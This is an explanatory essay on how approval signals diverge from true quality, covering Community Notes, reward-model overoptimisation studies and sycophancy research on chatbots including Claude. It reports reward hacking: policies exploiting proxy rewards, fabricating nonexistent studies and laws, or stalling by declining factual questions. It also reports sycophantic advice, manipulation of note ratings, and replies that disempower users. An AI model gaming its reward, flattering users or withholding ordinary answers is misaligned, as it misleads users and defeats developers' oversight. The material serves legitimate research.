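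Suppose 900 raters from one camp ($f_u = 1$) and 100 from the other ($f_u = -1$) rate two notes, with a baseline of 0.2 and no differences in leniency.

| | Helpful, larger camp | Helpful, smaller camp | Helpful, all raters | Score $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 95% | 15% | 87% | 0.35 |
| Note 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 |

A simple vote would favour note 1. The formula attributes most of that note's support to viewpoint, so X would show only note 2. The score depends on the midpoint between the two camps, and it would be the same if they were equally large.

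The real fit also penalises large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for $i_u$ and $i_n$ and 0.03 for the viewpoint terms. The fit therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible, and a note needs a fair number of ratings before its score can move far from zero.

*Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that X uses a single scale of viewpoints to avoid fitting noise. This is a limitation if people also divide along a second line. For example, a note could get support from both political camps but still divide raters by country, and the formula might count it as having broad support.

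### Does agreement between camps mean that a note is right?

Requiring both camps to agree removes errors that only one camp makes, but it leaves errors they share and blocks accurate notes that one camp rejects. Measuring the gap therefore requires both the share of published notes that are accurate and the share of accurate notes that X publishes.

Much of the research does not measure what is lost when feedback is combined. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditing the Auditors* that studies have mainly examined how notes affect users' behaviour and the spread of posts, and that there is no ground truth for how helpful a note is.

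*Fact-check?* (2026) comes closer by comparing accurate and inaccurate posts that users had asked to have verified. In every topic, the inaccurate posts were more likely to have a published note, which suggests that notes tend to go to the right posts. But this only tests where notes appear, and a note on a false post can itself be wrong. Few posts had a published note at all, from 1.9% in sports to 5.1% in technology.

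A direct test would have experts judge a random sample of notes without knowing their status. The sample would need to include unpublished notes, because most notes never appear. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counts 1.85 million notes in data up to January 2025. X was showing 7.9% of them and had classified 4.0% as not helpful. The other 88.1% still needed more ratings, even though 59.7% of all individual ratings were "helpful".

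Suppose experts found 95% of published notes accurate, 50% of those still waiting and 20% of those classified as not helpful. Readers could trust the notes they saw, but X would be showing only about 14% of its accurate notes. An audit of published notes alone would not detect the accurate notes that were left out.

Waiting for agreement also delays notes. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites an average delay of 15.5 hours and says that many helpful notes never appear. According to research that Alimohammadi and colleagues cite, posts get about 50% fewer reposts if a note appears within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it takes about 48 hours. An accuracy audit still counts an accurate note as a success when it arrives after two days, though by then it does little for readers.

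### Conformity and manipulation

Agreement between camps is informative only if raters give their own opinions. In September 2022, the system began scoring contributors by how often their ratings matched a note's final verdict, and contributors needed a high enough score to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after October 1 of that year.

The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there were closer to the centre on average. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between a rater's alignment with a note and the rating they gave dropped from 0.792 to 0.525. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that minority raters began to anticipate the majority's verdict.

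This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on the platform could explain part of the shift, and some raters may have changed their minds. The researchers checked one alternative explanation by comparing existing users with people who joined after the change, and found a larger shift among existing users. If their interpretation is right, the formula would record more agreement between camps without the notes becoming more accurate. They propose judging contributors by how predictable their ratings are after the formula accounts for viewpoint and leniency, instead of by whether they side with the majority. This method predicted new ratings better, but that doesn't show it is better at identifying accurate notes.

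Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at xAI, found that small coordinated groups could also deliberately push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the publication threshold. The researchers have since added countermeasures to X's system.

### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rate them, and X now works this way. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported an 86% increase in published notes. Most of the published AI notes were on posts for which no person had proposed a note, so AI has reduced the problem of missing notes.

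*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared notes written by one AI writer with notes written by people on X. Only 13.07% of the AI notes were published, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. But raters also rejected fewer of the AI notes (1.12%, compared with 4.13%), and average scores were about the same. The AI submitted its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which makes a note less likely to be either published or rejected. The higher publication rate for human notes therefore doesn't show that people write better notes.

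Some AI note-writing systems are optimized directly for ratings. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes "Supernotes", for which a language model drafts several notes and a second model predicts how a varied group of raters would judge each one. The system keeps the draft with the highest predicted rating, and contributors rated the results as significantly more helpful than the best human notes. This is best-of-N sampling against a model of human approval, so it should produce high ratings whether or not the notes are more accurate. To compare accuracy, experts would have to check AI and human notes on the same posts without knowing who wrote them.

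## Measuring how the gap grows as a system is optimised for approval

The more drafts the Supernotes system compares, the more its choice depends on errors in the predicted ratings. A gap measured on ordinary drafts therefore understates the gap in the notes readers see. Likewise, for any system that a developer keeps optimising for approval, a gap measured earlier understates the later gap.

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An audit of randomly chosen answers would find no average gap between score and quality. If the system keeps the highest-scoring of 10 answers, the average score rises to 2.2, of which 1.1 is quality and 1.1 is error. With 100 answers, quality and error contribute 1.8 each. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring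 answers more likely.

In this example, quality keeps rising, but only half as fast as the score. In real systems, quality can also start to fall, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

### Gao and colleagues' procedure

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human judges. Their procedure had five steps.

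1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth.
2. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, 10% of which they kept for testing.
3. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
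4. They optimised a policy against each proxy, either by best-of-N sampling or by reinforcement learning.
5. They scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model, and plotted both scores against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy.

Taking the square root makes $d$ behave more like a distance, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in a policy.

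The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas described the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

Here $a$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ how strongly further optimisation reduces that improvement. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error instead of deriving them. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then checked its predictions up to N = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in quality.

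### Reading the curve

For best-of-N sampling with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score peaks where $a - 2bd = 0$, at $d = 2.5$. The KL divergence there is 6.25 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Solving $\log N - (N-1)/N = 6.25$ gives about 1,400 samples.

The table also includes a proxy whose score rises by 1.2 per unit of $d$. This linear rise is a simplification, though Gao and colleagues' proxy scores did rise roughly in proportion to $d$.

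| Samples (N) | $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 1.16 | 2.63 |

The gap between the proxy and gold scores reaches 1.75 before quality starts to fall. A developer who measured a gap of 0.29 at four samples and assumed it would stay there would be badly wrong by 1,400 samples. Comparing only the gold scores at 100 and 60,000 samples would also mislead, because they are almost equal even though the proxy score is two-thirds higher at 60,000.

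For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $\log d = a/b - 1$. With the same $a$ and $b$, that would be about 3,000 nats, so $b$ has a different meaning in each formula and has to be fitted separately. The peak is also sensitive to $b$. With $a = 1$, raising $b$ from 0.4 to 0.5 moves it from 20 nats to 7.4. Early measurements from a run can therefore give only a rough estimate of when quality will start to fall.

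Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so quality held up for longer. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat guessing, whatever their size. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same difference between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes.

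They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, and at some point the extra length stops helping. Random errors like those in the opening example would slow the improvement but could not reverse it.

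### The same pattern in other kinds of training

Some methods skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, compared with the starting model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts, measuring how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

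This win rate also rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a loose limit on KL divergence mostly did best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall but not one particular equation.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how few constraints the comparisons place on the policy. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared answer C with anything. DPO's objective is at its optimum whenever A and B are equally likely, so a policy that gives each half the time is optimal, but so is one that nearly always gives C.

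*Better Call Reward* (2026) used the correct answers to legal questions as its reference, so it didn't need a gold model. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right and corrected only 4. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

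The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats. Training software often logs an average per token, and if it did so here, the KL divergence for a whole answer would be much larger. KL divergences from different studies can be compared only if each study states whether its figure is per token or per answer.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, put a number on how much of an improvement is real. They standardised the proxy and gold scores to a common scale and calculated

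$$1 - \frac{\text{rise in gold score}}{\text{rise in proxy score}}.$$

If the proxy score rises by 2 points and the gold score by 1.2, the gold score fails to match 40% of the proxy's gain. In one run, this share was 7% after 50 steps of reinforcement learning and 39% after 600. Across the four combinations of policy and proxy, it ended between 41% and 66%.

The gold score levelled off in these runs instead of clearly falling. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs. The evidence for this is thin, because with a fifth of the usual penalty the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, which is within the range of 0 to 0.10 seen in the ordinary runs.

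Two proxies each agreed with the gold labels on 79.8% of held-out comparisons, but policies trained with them failed in different ways. Policies trained with one proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained with the other left most factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The unanswered share rose from 10% to 67% for one policy and from 21% to 98% for the other. A developer could not have predicted which failure to expect from the proxies' accuracy or the starting policies' answers.

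*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. These models did better on fixed test sets than models that gave only an answer, but usually produced worse policies. Partly trained reward models sometimes produced better policies than fully trained ones.

### How much optimisation the feedback can support

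Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain in true reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows.

The reasoning treats training as picking the best of many random draws. If answers' true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ answers is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and say nothing about the rest. If only a share $p$ of answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed

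$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Separately, a policy whose KL divergence from its starting point is at most $K$ nats cannot raise the average of a normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$ by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.001$, $\log(1+2pM)$ is 6.4. Setting the KL limit above 6.4 nats cannot increase the largest possible gain, while setting it lower may forgo some improvement. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.7 nats to this figure and about 5% to the largest possible gain. In practice a developer won't know $p$, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised measure of how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding how to change the KL limit as data accumulate than for choosing its initial value.

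To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used it to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score along each curve. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Across all ten settings, the line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. The lower values came from runs with noisy labels, in which about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

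These fits are excellent, but $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0% in the first case and fit slightly better when the smallest proxy had noisy labels. The square root fits clearly better only for the larger proxies. Each fit is also based on ten trained proxies.

The theory assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of its data, so optimising beyond the limit brings no benefit but does no harm. Gao and colleagues' curves show that it can do harm with real proxies. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning. They left policy training and human preferences to future work.

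### Heavy-tailed errors and the limits of KL penalties

Developers commonly add a KL penalty to keep the policy near answers that the reward model can score accurately. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It halted the policy at a smaller KL divergence but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Lambert claims in his textbook that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues measured this directly, though they warn that their result could depend heavily on their training settings.

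A penalty can also fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A tail is heavy if the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential, as $1/t^3$ does.

If errors have a $1/t^3$ tail, one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises the average reward by about 10, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that gives answers with errors above 100,000 just 0.01% of the time raises it by the same amount at 0.0024 nats, and the other 99.99% of its answers are no better than before training. By going further into the tail, a policy can reach any average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the reward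 were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.0024 nats could raise the average by at most 0.07 standard deviations.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found no clear examples. Scores on ordinary chatbot text were close to normally distributed. They also searched deliberately for high-reward inputs, but using the best one 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

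If these models are typical, heavy tails do not explain why quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality indefinitely. They therefore suspect that the errors depend on quality. Such dependence can cause problems even if errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors in both directions on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go to mediocre answers with large upward errors, and strong optimisation will select those. Kwa and colleagues also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy tails that the open ones lack.

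Capping the reward prevents runaway scores, but it also hides real differences where the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as with an agent that trades shares. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalises a policy more for making very rare answers common. For some kinds of heavy tail, this stops the reward from growing without limit. The new penalty doesn't make the reward model accurate on ordinary answers, so a gap can still grow within the permitted distance from the reference policy.

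### Whether a gold model can stand in for people

A gold model lacks the relevant human biases, such as trusting a confident tone more at the end of a long shift. The simulated curve compares the training reward with a stand-in for the human reward, so it leaves out any difference between the human reward and what developers want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work and cite a robot hand that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. People may also become worse judges as training goes on, as Wen and colleagues' raters did, while a gold model stays the same. For both reasons, the full gap could be larger than the simulated gap.

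The gold model can also be wrong about heavily optimised answers, because it too was trained on ordinary ones. If gold and proxy both overvalue bulleted lists, the curve will show the lists as an improvement. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by averaging the scores of two gold models from different families and comparing the resulting ranking with the judgements of LLMs from two other families, which agreed with it on 85% to 87% of pairs. This makes it unlikely that the ranking reflects a quirk of one model, but language models can share errors. The gold models did penalise some mistakes that the proxies missed. They scored replies that went along with a user's wrong suggestion 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower than other replies, while the proxies scored both about the same.

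Lambert describes a version from Bai and colleagues (2022) that uses real human comparisons. They split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then used one model to train the policy and the other to test it. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's score stopped appearing in the second's. This method takes little extra work for anyone who already has the comparisons, and it exposes errors that come from fitting a particular sample. Errors that raters make consistently appear in both halves, so both models learn them and their scores don't diverge.

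Simulated curves are therefore suitable for comparing reward models, training methods and amounts of data, because a flaw in the gold model is shared across the comparison and may partly cancel out. They are much weaker evidence about when to stop training a product that people will use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking the final system with new human judgements. A single check at the end can show that quality is poor, but not when it started to decline.

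### Running the curve with human audits

A developer can measure the curve with human raters by auditing a handful of saved versions of the policy. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grows roughly in proportion to training steps, so the versions can be evenly spaced by step. With a penalty, spacing them by measured KL divergence is better. Every version, including the starting one, should answer the same prompts.

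Each answer needs a reward score from the reward model, an approval score from raters working at the speed of ordinary users, and a correctness score from experts or unit tests. If reward keeps rising while approval levels off, the policy is exploiting the reward model. If reward and approval both rise while correctness does not, the policy is exploiting the raters, which a gold-model experiment would miss. Raters and experts should again work blind and see answers from all versions in random order, so that later versions don't look worse just because people became stricter over the weeks.

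Testing every version on the same prompts narrows the margin of error, as using the same answers did in the expert audit. If the answers to 8% of 500 prompts go from correct to wrong between two versions and 4% go from wrong to correct, accuracy has fallen by 4 percentage points, give or take 3.0. Testing five versions on 500 prompts each requires 2,500 expert labels.

That will rarely locate the peak exactly, because the curve is flat near the top, but the developer doesn't need the exact peak. In the best-of-N example, the gold score is 1.20 at both $d = 2$ (about 150 samples) and $d = 3$ (about 22,000 samples), compared with 1.25 at the peak. If the reward has kept rising between two audits but correctness has not measurably improved, the earlier version is the safer choice, since it gives up little quality and has a smaller gap. As with the best of several leaderboard scores, the developer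 should measure the chosen version's accuracy again on new prompts.

The audits can also supply new training data. The developer collects comparisons of the current policy's answers, trains a new reward model on them and continues. If this happens in $k$ rounds, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same in each, Gao and colleagues calculate that it adds

$$b\,d\,\log k$$

to the final gold score. With $b = 0.4$ and $d = 4.5$, going from one round to two adds about 1.2, and so does going from two rounds to four. The returns on each extra round therefore shrink even in theory, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes diminishing gains in experiments too. New labels from hurried raters also only bring the reward model back to what hurried raters approve of. To correct mistakes that the raters share, some of the labels have to come from experts.

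Wang and colleagues tried more continuous auditing. During training, they gave a random share of answers the gold score instead of the proxy score, and penalised any of these that the proxy had overrated by too much. They varied how often audits happened while keeping the expected penalty constant. LLM judges preferred the final policy to the starting one 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% when 2% of answers were audited with large penalties, and 71.4% when 20% were audited with small penalties.

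Each of these runs produced about 307,000 answers, so auditing 20% of them would require about 61,000 gold scores, or about 3,000 hours of human work at three minutes per score. Auditing even 2% would take about 300 hours, and it brought almost no improvement in this experiment. A developer with a limited budget for experts could use their labels to correct an LLM judge, then use the judge for the frequent audits. The labels used to measure the curve have to be separate from those used in training, because a policy trained on the auditors' verdicts may learn to exploit the auditors' mistakes as well.

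## Comparing approval with users' considered judgements and later conduct

Experts can check whether a program works, but they can't easily tell whether a social media feed suited its reader, or whether someone owed a friend an apology. In such cases the reference objective is the user's own interest, which researchers have to infer from what users say when asked directly, or from what they later say or do. Any of these can differ from the click or thumbs-up the system recorded.

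### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

In 2023, Twitter ordered its main timeline by predicting whether a user would reply to a tweet, retweet it or linger on it, among other reactions. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this ordering also gave people the tweets they said they wanted.

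In February of that year, 806 US users installed a browser extension that recorded and hid the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read the two sets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one (yes, no or indifferent).

Overall, participants rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. If half of all tweets got a yes (scored as 1), 30% indifference (0) and 20% a no (−1), the overall difference would be equivalent to about 5 tweets in 100 moving from indifference to a yes. The political difference would be equivalent to about 14 in 100 moving from a yes to indifference.

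Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological timeline, but when asked, users rated the algorithm barely better overall and worse on politics. The political tweets it picked expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.37).

The same people judged both sets of tweets, so differences between users can't explain the result. The study is less convincing as a measure of considered judgement, because people answered questions about some twenty tweets in a row and had little time to reflect. The same survey asked about hostility and how each tweet made the reader feel, which may have made people less tolerant of angry tweets than usual. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

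Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline of the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and partisan than the algorithm's timeline, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same, while hostility towards the reader's own side fell. This timeline closes the gap if the objective is to give people what they say they want, but not if it includes reducing hostility between political camps. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostile content fell sharply without increasing people's exposure to their own side.

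### Thumbs on conversations with Claude

A developer can also search its logs for conversations that may have harmed the user, then see how users rated them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this for Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

They had language models look for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leaves users with false beliefs, with moral judgements that aren't their own, or with actions that go against their values. For example, a chatbot might agree that colleagues are conspiring against the user, call a partner toxic, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged. The models rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. Of 1.5 million random conversations from December 2025, 0.076% had a severe risk of false beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle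 had a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

To compare risk with approval, Sharma and colleagues classified 563,612 conversations that users had chosen to rate between October 2024 and November 2025. Users rated 79.8% of them positively. The rate was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk, for each of the three kinds of risk.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. Positivity was again above the overall rate where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below it where they had acted against their values or taken on a moral judgement that wasn't theirs. In the latter conversations, users often expressed regret, for instance about sending a partner a message that Claude had written.

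One explanation is that people approve of bad help until they discover it was bad. Someone who regrets sending a message has discovered this, while someone who now believes a conspiracy theory has not and may still be grateful. If this is right, thumbs ratings are least reliable for errors users can't detect by themselves.

But the classifiers' method could produce much of the same contrast. They identified adopted beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which express satisfaction, and harmful actions partly from regret, which expresses dissatisfaction. A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down may simply record the same reaction again. The result for moral judgements is especially weak because the researchers found no real example to test that classifier on.

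### Other explanations for the higher ratings

The higher positivity rate in conversations that were merely at risk could come from how the classifier rated risk, rather than from people liking being misled. Its instructions treated pushback against Claude's claims as a sign of lower risk. Users who push back are probably less satisfied, so leaving them out of the at-risk group would raise its positivity rate whatever the others thought of Claude's claims. A developer could avoid this by giving the classifier the chatbot's replies without the user's reactions to them.

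Timing could also contribute. Positivity rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, as did the share of conversations at risk. Suppose positivity was 75% in the first half of a study and 83% in the second, with equal numbers of ratings, and the share at risk rose from 2% to 6%. If users rated risky and ordinary conversations alike within each half, the overall rate would be 79%, but the rate for risky conversations would be 81% because three-quarters of them came from the second half. Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns across subject areas but don't report a comparison within months.

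The classifier also made mistakes. On 50 conversations that a person had labelled, its rating matched the person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Even a one-level error can matter, because confusing mild with moderate moves a conversation into or out of the at-risk group. Mistakes unrelated to users' satisfaction would make the difference in positivity look too small, but mistakes that depend on how pleased a user sounds could create a difference where none exists.

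Each thumbs rating also applied to a whole conversation, so a user might have liked twenty useful replies and disliked the one that misled them. Because users saw no alternative replies, the ratings don't show whether they would have preferred a more careful one. The study is therefore good evidence that developers can't rely on thumbs ratings to detect these conversations, but weak evidence that people prefer them.

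### Selecting replies with a preference model

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affect a chatbot's behaviour only if developers use them in training, directly or through a reward model. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a reward model (they call it a preference model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

A language model wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with an opportunity for a disempowering reply, such as a user asking the chatbot to confirm a belief or make a decision. The researchers kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a chatbot they had told to be as validating and decisive as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 replies to each, and the reward model chose among them by best-of-N sampling. For comparison, the researchers used one selector that always avoided disempowering replies and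 another that always chose them.

On these prompts, using the ordinary reward model to choose from more replies barely changed the share of chosen replies that were disempowering. Its scores were therefore almost unrelated, on average, to whether a reply was disempowering. Optimising for thumbs ratings might have increased that share.

The prompts were artificial and not representative of ordinary use. The grader that labelled the replies was also inconsistent, and sometimes gave different labels to replies with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". In one published pair, a parent asks what to do about a three-year-old who is screaming because the television is off. Both replies recommend keeping it off, but one gives firm instructions and the other adds that the parent knows the child best. The reward model scored the firm reply higher, at 1.25 compared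 with 0.56. The grader labelled that reply disempowering, though it is hard to see what the parent would have lost by getting it.

### An experiment with agreeable and critical advice

Randomly assigning people to different advice provides the comparison that the Claude logs lack. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used random assignment to study *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Science* published a version of the paper in 2026.

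In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict from Reddit, imagined that they had written the post, and read an AI reply that told them they were either right or wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version relative to the critical one, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

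| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more than the critical one. A developer who compared them by ratings or expected reuse would have released the sycophantic version. Participants described it as objective or fair about as often as the critical version, which suggests they were not knowingly choosing comfort over honesty.

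The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of flattery, because it compared a flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". If, for example, criticism lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.8 points compared with a neutral conversation, flattery would account for only 0.23 points of the 1.03-point difference.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Cheng and Lee, later compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, they report that, in a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame isn't the same as unwillingness to apologise, but the result suggests that part of the earlier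 effect may have come from the critical chatbot.

Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody established who had been at fault, so it is also unclear how many participants had something to repair. Someone who did nothing wrong may have no reason to apologise, so a lower score is a loss only for those who were at fault. The researchers measured intentions immediately after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

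### Reddit verdicts as a reference

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 ordinary language models take the user's side. One was a version of GPT-4o from before the 2025 update that users criticised as too flattering. The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that newspaper-style columnists or Reddit users had already answered. They calculated an endorsement rate, which counts only replies that explicitly approve or disapprove of what the person did.

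The human rate was 39%, and the paper gives the models' average rate as "47% higher". The models endorsed users' actions 86% of the time if that means 47 percentage points, or 57% of the time if it means a relative increase of 47%. Percentage points are more likely, because the chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate and does the same for another test in which the human rate is zero, where a relative increase can't be calculated. If so, the abstract's statement that models affirm users' actions 50% more than humans do makes the difference sound smaller than it was.

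Even a rate of 86% would amount to explicit approval in only about a quarter of all replies, because the typical model explicitly took a position in 885 of them. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted the remaining replies in other ways.

The test with a human rate of zero used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers treated the top comment as the forum's verdict and selected only posts where that comment found the writer at fault. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of these cases.

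Answering at random would have cleared the writer in 50% of posts, so the average alone can't distinguish a bias towards users from a poor ability to predict the forum's verdicts. Testing on posts whose writers the forum had cleared would help tell them apart. A model that clears 51% of the writers the forum blamed and 95% of those the forum cleared is lenient, whereas a model that clears 51% of both groups is guessing.

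The human rate is zero only because the researchers selected posts where the verdict went against the writer. If new readers would clear the writer in 20% of these posts, a chatbot that matched those readers perfectly would look 20 points too lenient. Early votes may also partly explain why the top comment ranked first, as the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues suggests. Both the forum's readers and the chatbot have only the writer's account of the conflict.

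Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human replies to the advice requests probably reflect American norms, and say they are not trying to define ideal behaviour. The forum's verdicts can show that chatbots depart from what the forum's users consider acceptable, but not that those users are right. The verdicts would be more convincing if the study had kept only posts on which a new and more varied panel overwhelmingly agreed.

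### Regret and the charge of paternalism

Researchers who call advice harmful may disagree with users about how to live. In another example from the Claude study, a tired and hungry user with a report due that afternoon asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". The reply that made the decision counted as disempowering, and the one that handed it back did not. If the user wanted someone else to decide, the reward model correctly preferred the first reply.

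Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and argue that people have to discover their own values. But a single conversation seldom reveals those values, so the classifier has to rely on the researchers' view of when handing over a decision is risky.

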